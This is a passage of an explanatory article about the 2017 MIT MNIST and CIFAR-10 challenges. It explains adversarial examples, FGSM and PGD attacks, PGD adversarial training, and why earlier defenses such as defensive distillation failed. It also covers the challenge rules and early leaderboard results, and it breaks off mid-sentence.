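# The 2017 MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges to attack adversarially trained models

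## What is an adversarial attack, and why did a lab invite attacks on its own models?

In the summer of 2017, Aleksander Madry's lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened the MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges, two public contests in attacking image classifiers. The lab had trained one classifier on handwritten digits and another on small photographs to withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has changed slightly to make a model misclassify them. Anyone could submit altered test images. The lab ran its classifier on them, published the resulting accuracy, and ranked the attacks on a leaderboard, with the lowest accuracy at the top.

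MNIST is a collection of 70,000 greyscale images of the digits 0 to 9, each 28 pixels square. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels square, in ten classes such as truck and airplane. Each collection includes 10,000 test images. By 2017, neural networks could classify unaltered images from both collections accurately. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) reports an accuracy of 99.4% for an ordinary network on MNIST and about 95% for the best networks on CIFAR-10.

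### Small changes and the budget for them

A classifier of this kind turns an image into ten scores, called logits, one for each class. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, and the classifier picks the class with the highest probability. Attacking the classifier means looking for an image close to the original for which a wrong class gets the highest probability.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to explain why such images lie so close to the originals. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixels and the weights have average absolute value $m$. An attacker who moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$. This change grows with the number of pixels, even though each pixel still moves by only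 $\varepsilon$. For an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels, $m = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 0.3$ give a score change of about 2.4, which softmax turns into about a tenfold change in the odds between two classes. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and his co-authors argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

Both challenges limited attackers in the way this argument suggests. Write $x$ for the original image and $x'$ for the altered one. The rule was

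$$\|x' - x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i| \le \varepsilon .$$

The symbol on the left is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single pixel, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. An attacker may change every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$. For MNIST the budget was 0.3 on a scale where 0 is black and 1 is white. For CIFAR-10 it was 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, about 3% of the range, and it applied to each colour value separately.

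A change of 0.3 is easy to see, but it is still reasonable to expect a digit classifier to withstand it, because MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, and Goodfellow and colleagues observed that people have no difficulty reading digits under changes of about that size. The ceiling is 0.5, because beyond that an attacker can turn every image the same grey, and no classifier could do better than guess.

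How much the attacker knows matters as much as the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients, which show how a small change in each pixel would affect the output. In a transfer attack, the weights are hidden, so the attacker trains a substitute model, builds adversarial examples against it, and tries them on the target, where they often work too. Carlini and Wagner trained two ordinary MNIST networks on separate halves of the training data and built adversarial examples against the first; 98% of them also worked on the second, though at more than twice the overall distortion that a white-box attack needed. The challenges began with transfer attacks and later moved to white-box ones. The transfer phase was the easier test for the defender, since a model that resists white-box attacks also resists transfer attacks.

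### FGSM and PGD

Attackers search for adversarial inputs by maximizing a smooth surrogate loss. Accuracy can't guide the search because it stays constant as a pixel changes, then jumps when the predicted class flips, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The usual surrogate is cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives the correct class a low probability. Another is the margin by which the highest logit among the wrong classes exceeds the correct class's logit.

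The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced, takes one full-size step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here $L$ is the loss, $\theta$ the model's weights, $y$ the correct label and $\nabla_x L$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. The attack uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by exactly $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$, this one step gave an undefended MNIST network an error rate of 89.4%.

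On a linear model FGSM is the best possible attack within the budget. On a deep network the loss surface bends, and the gradient at the starting image may be a poor guide to what lies 0.3 away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps, computes the gradient afresh at each, and returns to the allowed region whenever a step leaves it. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the paper behind the challenges, made it their main tool for attack and defense alike:

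$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal S}\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big).$$

The step size is $\alpha$, the set $\mathcal S$ contains every change within the budget, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which replaces a point outside the region with the nearest point inside it. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection clips each pixel separately. A pixel more than $\varepsilon$ from its original value is moved back to a distance of $\varepsilon$, and one outside the range from 0 to 1 is set to the nearer of 0 and 1.

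Take four pixels of an MNIST image partway through an attack, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.01$ (the numbers are invented for illustration):

| Pixel | Original | Now | Gradient | After the step | Allowed range | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.120 | +0.004 | 0.130 | 0.00 to 0.30 | 0.130 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.695 | +2.100 | 0.705 | 0.10 to 0.70 | 0.700 |
| C | 1.00 | 0.850 | −0.030 | 0.840 | 0.70 to 1.00 | 0.840 |
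| D | 0.00 | 0.005 | −0.500 | −0.005 | 0.00 to 0.30 | 0.000 |

Pixel B's gradient is about 500 times as large as pixel A's, but both take the same step of 0.01. The step carries B past its budget, so the projection pulls it back to 0.70. D would go below black, so it stops at 0. The attack then computes a new gradient at the new image and repeats. Mądry and colleagues used 40 such steps on MNIST, enough to move a pixel by 0.4 in total. On CIFAR-10 they used 7 steps of size 2 within the budget of 8. In both cases, a pixel can move from its original value to the edge of its range with steps left over.

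### Why a failed attack proves little

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. For a model $f$ and $n$ test images, its true value is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \mathbf 1\big[f(x_i+\delta) = y_i\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An image contributes 1 only if the model gets it right under every permitted change $\delta$.

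Nobody can check every permitted change to an image. Even if each pixel could take only 256 shades, an MNIST image would have more than $10^{1400}$ permitted variants. An experimenter can try only a few, and some of the untried ones might fool the model, so a measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true one. If PGD leaves a model at 90%, the true figure might be 89% or zero. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe two ways to evaluate robustness. An evaluator can attack the model, which gives an upper bound, or construct a proof, which gives a lower bound. Proofs were sounder but much harder, and every attempt up to then had relied on approximations.

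The bound tightens as the attacks improve. PGD climbs to a local maximum of the loss, and which one it reaches depends on where it starts. A random restart runs it again from another random point inside the budget, and the image counts as misclassified if any run succeeds. Mądry and colleagues measured the accuracy of one MNIST network under several attacks. It was 95.6% under FGSM, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, 91.8% with 100 steps, and 89.3% with 20 restarts of the 100-step attack.

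The same rule applies across different attacks. Suppose one attack succeeds on images 1 and 2 out of ten, and a second on images 2 and 3. Each alone gives an accuracy of 80%. But an attacker can choose the better attack for each image, so the model fails on three images and its accuracy is 70%. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues recommend scoring by the worst result for each image in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to such testing that Madry co-wrote. They call robustness a "negative goal" because it is a claim that no attack works. The only support for that claim is a record of serious attempts that failed.

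### The defenses that fell in 2016 and 2017

By mid-2017, researchers had a poor record of evaluating their own defenses. The best-known case was defensive distillation. In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) reported that it cut an attack's success rate from 95% to less than 0.5%. The method first trains a network with its logits divided by a constant $T$, the temperature, before softmax. This network's output probabilities on the training images then serve as labels for training a second network with the same architecture and temperature. After training, the second network runs with $T$ set back to 1.

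That last step explains the result. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger to compensate. Once the division is removed, softmax receives very large inputs, the probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1, and the gradient becomes so small that a computer rounds it to zero. The adversarial examples still exist, but attacks that rely on that gradient can't find them. Researchers came to call this gradient masking. Papernot and his co-authors had noticed that the gradients shrank by a factor of $10^{30}$, and gave this as the reason the defense worked.

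In July 2016 Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the defense also held against FGSM. The same month Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, broke it. They modified the earlier attack by dividing the logits by $T$ again before computing gradients and making two other small changes, and succeeded on 96.4% of MNIST images. Their stronger attacks that August succeeded on every image. They also reran the experiment that had seemed to show protection growing with temperature. The old attack's success rate fell from 91% at $T = 1$ to 0.5% at $T = 100$. With the new attack, they found essentially no relation between temperature and the size of the change an attacker needed, so all the apparent gain had come from the weakness of the old attack. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017),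 which proposed a revised version, starts from the concession that attackers could evade the original.

Other researchers had meanwhile turned from classifying adversarial examples correctly to detecting and rejecting them. In May 2017 Carlini and Wagner tested ten such detectors from seven papers and evaded all ten. Against white-box attacks, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data. One detector caught 99% of the examples produced by simple attacks such as FGSM. Against a stronger attack that did not try to evade it, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of ordinary images. Another detector worked on MNIST because the border pixels of real digits are almost always black and those of adversarial examples were not. On CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border, it detected no difference between real and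 adversarial images.

The detector that held up best ran the network many times with random parts switched off and rejected images on which the answers disagreed. Carlini and Wagner's first white-box attack failed, with 60% of its examples still detected. They traced the failure to their own surrogate loss, whose scale varied too much for gradient descent to handle, and replaced it with one that averaged over many random settings. The new attack succeeded 98% of the time. It needed larger changes than before, so they called this the one defense they had not completely broken, but on CIFAR-10 the changes remained invisible. If they had stopped after the first attack, a careful white-box test by two experts would have made the defense look much stronger than it was.

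Combining weak defenses did not help either. In June 2017, *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He, Wei and colleagues) examined three combinations and found that attacks designed for each one succeeded with little distortion. Attacks built for a particular defense are called adaptive attacks, and defenders hardly ever ran them on their own work. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues reported that almost none of the defenses were tested this way in 2017, a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. Testing other researchers' defenses was also laborious. Seven of the ten detectors came without code, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild those seven before attacking them.

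### What the lab asked for

The MIT paper appeared that same June, reporting robust accuracies of 89% on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10 under the strongest white-box attacks the lab had tried. These were upper bounds from defenders, like the figures that had recently collapsed. Another reason for doubt was that the lab had trained its networks on adversarial examples made by PGD, which was also the main attack in its tests. Carlini and colleagues later warned that this is likely to overestimate robustness, since a network can adapt to the attack used in training and remain vulnerable to others.

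Madry and colleagues thought that secure networks were "within reach". They invited other researchers to attack theirs to measure the networks' robustness more accurately, and they hoped this would lead to new attack methods. The announcement of the MNIST contest (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) states two aims: to clarify the state of the art in adversarial robustness on that dataset, and to offer a format that later work on defenses could adopt, so that results would be easier to reproduce and compare. *cifar10 challenge* (Madry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) repeats both aims for CIFAR-10. The lab made the training code and network architecture public from the start, but kept the weights secret at first and promised to release them later.

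An open contest gives the search for better attacks to people who benefit from finding them. A model's accuracy under their attacks is still only an upper bound on its accuracy under the worst possible attack, but it is stronger evidence of robustness the more people try to lower it and the harder they try.

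## How were the two models trained?

Mądry and colleagues trained both networks on the worst version of each image that their own attack could find. Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ small on average over images $x$ and correct labels $y$. The MIT lab put an attacker inside that average:

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb E_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

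The inner maximization is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change $\delta$ to an image that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is the defender's problem of adjusting the weights to make the average of these worst losses small. This average, $\rho(\theta)$, is the adversarial loss.

A small enough adversarial loss would guarantee that an image has no adversarial example within the budget. Cross-entropy is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives the correct class. If the maximum loss over all permitted changes to the image is below $\log 2$, about 0.69, then $p$ always stays above one half, so the network still classifies the image correctly. But this holds only for the true maximum, which PGD may not find.

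For a linear classifier the inner problem has an exact answer, which gives some feel for what this kind of training does. Take two classes with labels $y = \pm 1$, a score $w \cdot x$ and the usual logistic loss. FGSM finds the worst change here, so (ignoring the limits at black and white) the worst loss is

$$\log\Big(1 + \exp\big(-\,y\,w\cdot x + \varepsilon \textstyle\sum_i |w_i|\big)\Big).$$

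The attacker subtracts $\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|$ from the margin of the correct answer, which came to about 2.4 in the earlier MNIST example. Training can counter this by increasing the margin or shrinking the weights. Dropping a pixel helps if it adds less to the margin than the attacker can subtract through its weight. No such formula exists for a deep network, so the lab used PGD to approximate the maximum loss.

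Mądry and colleagues trace the objective to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked on such problems from 1939, and credit three groups with applying it to adversarial examples in 2015. Those groups mostly approximated the inner maximum with a single step, much like FGSM, while the MIT lab used many steps.

### One training step

PGD adversarial training repeats the following cycle tens of thousands of times:

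1. The program draws a batch of training images and their labels. For CIFAR-10 the batch size was 128.
2. It moves each image to a random point within the perturbation budget.
3. It holds the network's weights fixed and runs PGD from that point, changing the pixels to raise the loss.
4. It feeds the altered images to the network in place of the originals, with the correct labels unchanged, and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights.
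5. It moves the weights a small distance against that gradient, which lowers the loss on the altered images.

The network changes slightly after each batch, so the program has to run the attack from scratch on the next one. Adversarial examples from early in training would be of little use later, because the network would have learned to classify many of them correctly. The lab therefore could not build a large set once and train on it.

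Random restarts make PGD a stronger test, but Mądry and colleagues did not use them in training. They saw no benefit in trying several starts per batch, because each image comes up many times over a training run and gets a new random starting point each time.

Computing the attack takes up most of the training time. Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass through the network for each batch. An attack with $k$ steps adds $k$ more of each, so Mądry and colleagues put the running time at $k+1$ times that of ordinary training. That is 41 times for MNIST, which uses 40 steps, and 8 times for CIFAR-10, which uses 7. The factor of 41 is manageable because the MNIST network is small, but each extra attack step takes much longer on the much larger CIFAR-10 network.

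### Why the gradient at the attacked image is the right one

Step 4 treats the altered image as ordinary training data. This is not obviously valid, because the worst perturbation changes when the weights change, and the gradient in step 4 doesn't account for this.

Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, justifies ignoring it. Write $g(\theta, \delta)$ for the loss at one image under the change $\delta$, and $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in \mathcal S} g(\theta, \delta)$ for the worst loss. If the loss has a continuous gradient in the weights and a single change $\delta^*$ attains the maximum, then

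$$\nabla \phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta^*).$$

To calculate how the worst-case loss responds to a small change in the weights, one can find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed, and differentiate the loss with respect to the weights. Suppose an attacker had only two options, A with a loss of 2.0 and B with a loss of 1.5. A tiny change in the weights would shift both losses slightly, but A's would still be higher, so the maximum would change at the same rate as A's loss. With a continuous range of options, one close to A may overtake it, but for small changes in the weights the resulting error is negligible compared with the change itself.

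Two of the theorem's assumptions fail for these networks, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledge:

- **The loss is not continuously differentiable.** The networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, and the gradient jumps at zero. Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values, causes similar jumps. The lab's answer is that the points where this happens have measure zero, so training should practically never land on one.
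- **PGD does not find the true maximum.** It stops at or near a local one. The lab's answer is to consider a smaller region $\mathcal S'$ around that point, within which the local maximum is the highest. The theorem applies there, so the weight update still lowers the loss against an attacker confined to $\mathcal S'$.

The second failure matters more because an update that protects the network inside $\mathcal S'$ may not protect it elsewhere in the budget, and a real attacker can use the whole budget. On this point, the lab relied on experiments in which PGD reached similar loss values from many starting points.

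Ties cause a further problem. Suppose two perturbations tie for the highest loss, and that increasing some weight by one unit would raise the loss under the first by 1 and lower the loss under the second by 2. Decreasing the weight lowers the first loss but raises the second by twice as much, so the worst loss goes up. Mądry and colleagues state as a corollary that moving against the gradient at any maximizer lowers the worst loss, but they prove only that moving along the gradient raises it. When several perturbations tie, the second claim does not imply the first.

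So the theorem motivates the method but doesn't prove that it works on these networks. The practical evidence for the method is that the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training on both datasets.

### The two recipes

Both networks are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs.

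| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | two convolutional layers with 32 and 64 filters, then a layer of 1,024 units | ResNet with its main layers widened tenfold, to 160, 320 and 640 filters |
| Budget $\varepsilon$ | 0.3 on a 0–1 scale | 8 on a 0–255 scale |
| PGD steps in training | 40 | 7 |
| Step size | 0.01 | 2 |
| Start of each attack | random | random |

The MNIST network applies 2×2 max-pooling after each convolutional layer. With ordinary training, its accuracy was 99.2% on unaltered test images but only 6.4% under FGSM attack.

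A residual network (ResNet) is a deep network in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, which makes it easier to train many layers. The lab gave the main layers of an existing design ten times as many filters. A convolutional layer has a separate set of weights for each pair of input and output maps, so a layer with ten times as many of both has about a hundred times as many weights. The lab also randomly cropped and flipped the training photographs, a standard way to add variety to a small dataset, and standardized the pixel values of each image.

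The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each update. In the CIFAR-10 challenge code, it was 0.1 for the first 40,000 updates, 0.01 up to update 60,000 and 0.001 after that, according to *pytorch adversarial training*, a later reimplementation that follows the same schedule. With batches of 128 and 50,000 training images, the first drop comes after about 100 passes through the data. The reimplementation trained with the same attack settings and reached 86.66% accuracy on unaltered test images, compared with the lab's 87.3%.

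### What the lab measured

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* exists in several versions, and some of its experiments changed between them. The white-box accuracies are the same in every version from June 2017 to September 2019, including the one published at the ICLR conference in 2018. Numbers below that appear in only some versions are given with the version they come from.

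On MNIST, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unaltered images, or clean accuracy, only slightly. The adversarially trained model scored 98.8%, compared with 99.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training, a difference of about 40 mistakes on 10,000 test images.

Mądry and colleagues also varied the loss that PGD maximized. Accuracy was 93.2% after a single 40-step run on cross-entropy, 94.0% after the same run on the margin between the logits, and 93.9% after a variant that kept pushing until the wrong logit led by 50. A targeted attack, which aims for a particular wrong class, lowered accuracy to 92.7%. Adding more steps and restarts had a larger effect than changing the loss, together lowering accuracy by almost four points, to 89.3%.

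CIFAR-10 was much harder. Mądry and colleagues trained two sizes of network in three ways each and attacked all six with full knowledge of the weights. "Narrow" is the original ResNet and "wide" is the version with ten times as many filters:

| Network | Trained on | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | unaltered images | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
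| Narrow | FGSM examples | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Narrow | PGD examples | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | unaltered images | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD examples | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The last row describes the training method behind the CIFAR-10 challenge. PGD adversarial training raised accuracy under the 20-step attack from 3.5% to 45.8%. It also lowered clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3%, so the network made more than two and a half times as many mistakes on unaltered images. The attack still succeeded on nearly half of the images that the network classified correctly without it. The lab called the robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory".

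On CIFAR-10, a 30-step PGD attack with the margin loss left the model with 46.8% accuracy, slightly more than the 45.8% left by the 20-step attack on cross-entropy. The lab used 20 steps for its hardest test because other settings did not lower accuracy significantly. Unlike the MNIST results, the CIFAR-10 results include no attack with many restarts, so the 45.8% comes from a less thorough search than the 89.3% on MNIST.

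In the ICLR version, Mądry and colleagues add that both the MNIST network and the wide CIFAR-10 network reached 100% accuracy under PGD on their own training images, which for CIFAR-10 meant all 50,000 photographs. This robustness did not fully carry over to new images. The wide CIFAR-10 network resisted a 7-step attack on only half of the test photographs. For MNIST, the gap between training and test accuracy under attack was about 7 points.

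Later work found that long training makes this gap worse. A 2020 paper on robust overfitting showed that in PGD adversarial training, the error on attacked test images starts to rise after the first drop in the learning rate, even as the fit to the training images keeps improving. Stopping early avoids this rise. The MIT lab ran its full training schedule, so an earlier copy of its CIFAR-10 network might well have been more robust than the one it offered for attack.

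### How much network does robustness need?

Ordinary training requires a network to put each training image on the correct side of the boundary between classes, and adversarial training extends this to every image within $\varepsilon$ of the original, which together form a box around it. A straight line that separates two sets of points can still cut through the boxes around them. Separating the boxes may take a much more crooked boundary, and a network needs more capacity, meaning more filters and units, to represent one.

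Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST with a series of networks. The smallest had two convolutional layers, with 2 and 4 filters, and a layer of 64 units. They doubled all three numbers repeatedly, up to 16 times the original size. The largest network therefore had 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 units, the same as the challenge network.

When the lab trained small networks against PGD, they learned to assign the same class to every image, although the same architecture could classify digits accurately after ordinary training. Assigning one class to everything is perfectly robust, since no perturbation changes the answer, and it is right about a tenth of the time. A network too small to be both accurate and robust can lower its adversarial loss by becoming less accurate.

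These details come from the September 2019 version. The November 2017 version describes a series that starts with 8 units in the last hidden layer and uses a budget of 0.1 instead of 0.3, so the MNIST capacity curves in the two versions are not comparable.

On CIFAR-10, widening the PGD-trained network raised clean accuracy by 7.9 points, from 79.4% to 87.3%, but raised accuracy under 20-step PGD by only 2.1 points, from 43.7% to 45.8%. The effect on the training images was much larger. In the 2019 version, the average loss on adversarial training examples is 1.11 for the narrow network and 0.0218 for the wide one, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 33% and 98% for the correct class.

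Mądry and colleagues concluded that capacity is crucial for robustness, and expected larger networks to improve the CIFAR-10 results. The MNIST series supports that conclusion, since robust training did not work at all below a certain network size. The CIFAR-10 comparison supports it less strongly, because the wide network mostly gained a better fit to attacked training images and better accuracy on unaltered images, and gained little robustness on new photographs. The experiment also compared only two sizes, so it can't show whether a network of intermediate width would have done as well.

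Widening the network did not make it robust by itself. With ordinary training, the wide network had 3.5% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 0.8% for the narrow one.

### Why training on FGSM examples fails

Training against a 7-step attack takes eight times as much computation as ordinary training, while FGSM needs only one step and so takes twice as much. Mądry and colleagues note that earlier work on ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs, had concentrated on FGSM for this reason and had reported no significant benefit from iterative attacks.

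On CIFAR-10, the wide network trained with FGSM reached 95.1% accuracy against FGSM but 0.0% against 7-step PGD. Testing only with FGSM would have made the defense look nearly perfect. The training loss did not reveal the weakness either, because it measures success only against the attack used in training. In the 2019 version, the final loss was lower for the FGSM-trained wide network (0.00557) than for the PGD-trained one (0.0218).

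The FGSM column alone shows a sign of trouble, because the network scored higher on attacked images (95.1%) than on unaltered ones (90.3%). The MNIST figures in the 2019 version are more extreme. An FGSM-trained network scored 92.9% on unaltered digits, 99.9% on digits attacked with FGSM, and 0.0% on digits attacked with PGD.

The explanation is an effect called label leaking. FGSM computes its single step from the correct label, so the pattern it adds to the image contains information about that label. A network trained on thousands of these patterns can learn to infer the label from the pattern, without learning to classify the digit or photograph robustly. PGD makes this much harder because it starts from a random point and changes direction as it goes, so its examples are far more varied.

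Mądry and colleagues tried adding a small random change before FGSM's gradient step, but this did not expose the problem, and the FGSM-trained wide network still scored 95.0%. FGSM examples built on a separate, ordinarily trained wide network cut its accuracy to 53.7%. When an attack without access to the weights works better than one with access, that is a sign of gradient masking, which had also made defensive distillation look robust.

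How badly FGSM training fails depends on the budget. Close to the original image, the loss is nearly linear, so FGSM finds almost the same examples as PGD. In the November 2017 version of the paper, which ran the MNIST capacity experiments at a budget of 0.1, Mądry and colleagues headed their finding "Even weak adversaries benefit robustness", but noted that they saw no such benefit against iterative attacks on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8. By 2019, the MNIST experiments used 0.3, and the heading was "FGSM adversaries don't increase robustness (for large ε)". The two headings are compatible because they apply to different budgets, and the challenges used the large ones.

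The failure of FGSM training makes it more plausible that a PGD-trained network might resist only PGD. The lab's results are some evidence against this. Increasing the attack from 7 steps to 20 lowered the PGD-trained wide network's accuracy by 4.2 percentage points, whereas increasing it from one step to 7 reduced the FGSM-trained wide network's accuracy to zero. Changing the attack's loss function did not make the PGD-trained network's accuracy collapse either. But the lab only conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do much better than PGD.

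## What were the rules, and what happened while the weights were secret?

In the first phase of each contest, attackers could test that conjecture only indirectly, through transfer attacks. When Mądry and colleagues tried transfer attacks on their own networks, accuracy fell much less than it did under white-box attacks. On MNIST, the networks kept 95.4% accuracy under the strongest transfer attack and 89.3% under the strongest white-box attack. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 64.2% and 45.8%.

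### How a submission worked

Madry and colleagues released the training code, the architecture, a ready-made PGD attack and two trained networks. The public model was trained with PGD adversarial training, and the other, which the leaderboards call "naturally trained", with ordinary training. The target was a third network, the secret model, which differed from the public model only in its random start. The lab also withheld the random seed, the number that determines the initial weights, because an attacker who had it could have tried to retrain the same network with the public code.

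An entry went through these steps:

1. The attacker altered all 10,000 test images and saved them as one array. For MNIST this had 10,000 rows of 784 values between 0 and 1. For CIFAR-10 it had 10,000 images of 32×32×3 values between 0 and 255.
2. The attacker emailed the file to the lab.
3. The lab ran a script that checked the file against the rules and then ran the secret model on the images.
4. The lab replied with the overall accuracy and the model's prediction for each image.
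5. If the attack was valid and beat every earlier one, the lab put it at the top of the leaderboard. It might also list a weaker attack of a new type. It encouraged attackers to disclose their methods but did not require it.

Each image counted for 0.01 percentage points. A file could hold only one version of each image, so the attacker had to choose it without knowing whether it would work. This was a handicap compared with a white-box attack, in which the attacker can try many versions on the actual weights and keep one that works. The check in step 3 also ruled out attacks that ignored the per-pixel limit, such as the one Sharma and Chen (2017) transferred to the MNIST model in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*.

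### What the digest guaranteed

The lab published the SHA-256 digest of each secret model's file in advance, so that it could not retrain the model on the attacks it received, or replace it with a more robust one, without being detected. SHA-256 turns any file into a string of 64 characters, and any change to the file gives a completely different string. In 2017 nobody knew a practical way to produce two files with the same digest, or to recover a file from its digest.

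The lab's download script prints the digest of each model it fetches. After the lab released the weights, anyone could compare this digest with the published one. A match meant that the lab had chosen that exact file before publishing the digest.

The digest could not prove that the lab had run each entry on that file, but an attacker who had kept a submission could rerun it on the released weights and compare the predictions with those in the lab's reply. The digest also could not show how the lab had chosen the file, since a lab that trained ten networks and kept the most robust one could publish an equally valid digest. The MNIST secret model does not look hand-picked, though, because its accuracy under white-box PGD with many restarts was later measured at 89.62%, close to the 89.3% that the lab had reported for the network in its paper.

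### What the replies could teach an attacker

Attackers could learn more from the per-image predictions than from the accuracy. Florian Tramèr, who later led the study of adaptive attacks described earlier, sent two MNIST entries. The secret model misclassified 564 images in the first and 646 in the second. He could have assembled a third entry by keeping whichever version of each image had fooled the model. Without any improvement to either attack, that entry would have caused between 646 and 1,210 errors, for an accuracy between 87.90% and 93.54%. The published rules set no limit on the number of entries, but no leaderboard entry is described as a merger of this kind.

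An attacker could also have used the predictions to train a substitute model. According to *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), attackers who train a substitute on their own data rely partly on luck for their examples to transfer to the target. If they train it to imitate the target's outputs, the transfer rate rises as the substitute learns the target's decision boundary. Each reply from the lab contained 10,000 predictions on attacked images, the inputs where imitation matters most. But attackers already had the training code and data, so they could train a model very similar to the secret one without any replies. The replies could add only information about the effects of the secret model's random initialization.

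An attacker who gets much more feedback doesn't need a substitute model. *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019) presents SignHunter, which attacks a model using its responses to repeated queries. The paper reports results on both secret models, which had been released by then but were treated as black boxes, with a limit of 5,000 queries per image. During the contests, an email to the lab amounted to one query per image, so using the full budget would have taken 5,000 emails. The attack reduced accuracy to 91.47% on MNIST and 47.16% on CIFAR-10, lower than any black-box entry in either contest. Successful attacks took an average of 233 queries on MNIST and 569 on CIFAR-10.

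The CIFAR-10 result is almost as low as the 47.04% that a standard white-box attack reached on the same model in December 2017. So hiding the weights protected this model mainly because attackers could not query it freely.

### Dates and releases

Both contests were supposed to run for about two months, and both ran longer.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| First attacks on the leaderboard | 28 June 2017 | 12 July 2017 |
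| Extended deadline | 15 October | 15 October |
| Secret weights released | 19 October | 10 December |
| White-box leaderboard opened | 6 November | 10 December |

The lab announced the MNIST extension on 14 September, citing increased interest. For CIFAR-10, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) had planned to release the weights on 15 September but moved the deadline after requests from participants. They released the weights eight weeks after the new deadline and, in the same announcement, closed the contest to black-box entries.

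### The MNIST entries

The lab seeded the MNIST leaderboard with four standard attacks as reference points. Outsiders added four more.

| Attack | Source network | Submitted by | Date (2017) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvGAN | not stated | AdvGAN | 25 September | 92.76% |
| PGD | three adversarially trained copies | Florian Tramèr | 5 July | 93.54% |
| FGSM, margin loss | a different architecture, model B | Florian Tramèr | 29 June | 94.36% |
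| FGSM, margin loss | ordinarily trained network | the lab | 28 June | 96.08% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | ordinarily trained network | the lab | 28 June | 96.81% |
| Gaussian filter on selected pixels | public model | anonymous | 27 August | 97.33% |
| FGSM, cross-entropy | public model | the lab | 28 June | 97.66% |
| PGD, cross-entropy | public model | the lab | 28 June | 97.79% |

Most of the progress came in the first week, when Tramèr's two entries lowered the best accuracy by 2.54 points. AdvGAN lowered it by another 0.78 points almost three months later.

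Tramèr submitted his first entry one day after the seeded attacks. It used the same method as the best of them, a single FGSM step on the margin loss, but computed the gradient on model B, an architecture from a paper he had co-written on adversarial training. Changing the source network lowered accuracy by 1.72 points. It is unclear from the entry whether he trained model B normally or adversarially, so the architecture may not have been the only difference.

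The lab's own tests support this. Adversarial examples made with one FGSM step on model B left the paper's MNIST network with 95.4% accuracy. Examples made with PGD on an adversarially trained copy of the network left it with 95.7%, even with 100 steps and 20 restarts. This is surprising because Mądry and colleagues thought transfer attacks would probably be strongest between networks with the same architecture and training method.

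For his second entry, Tramèr used three adversarially trained copies of the network, each from its own random start, and ran PGD against all of them. The usual way to do this is to maximize the average loss,

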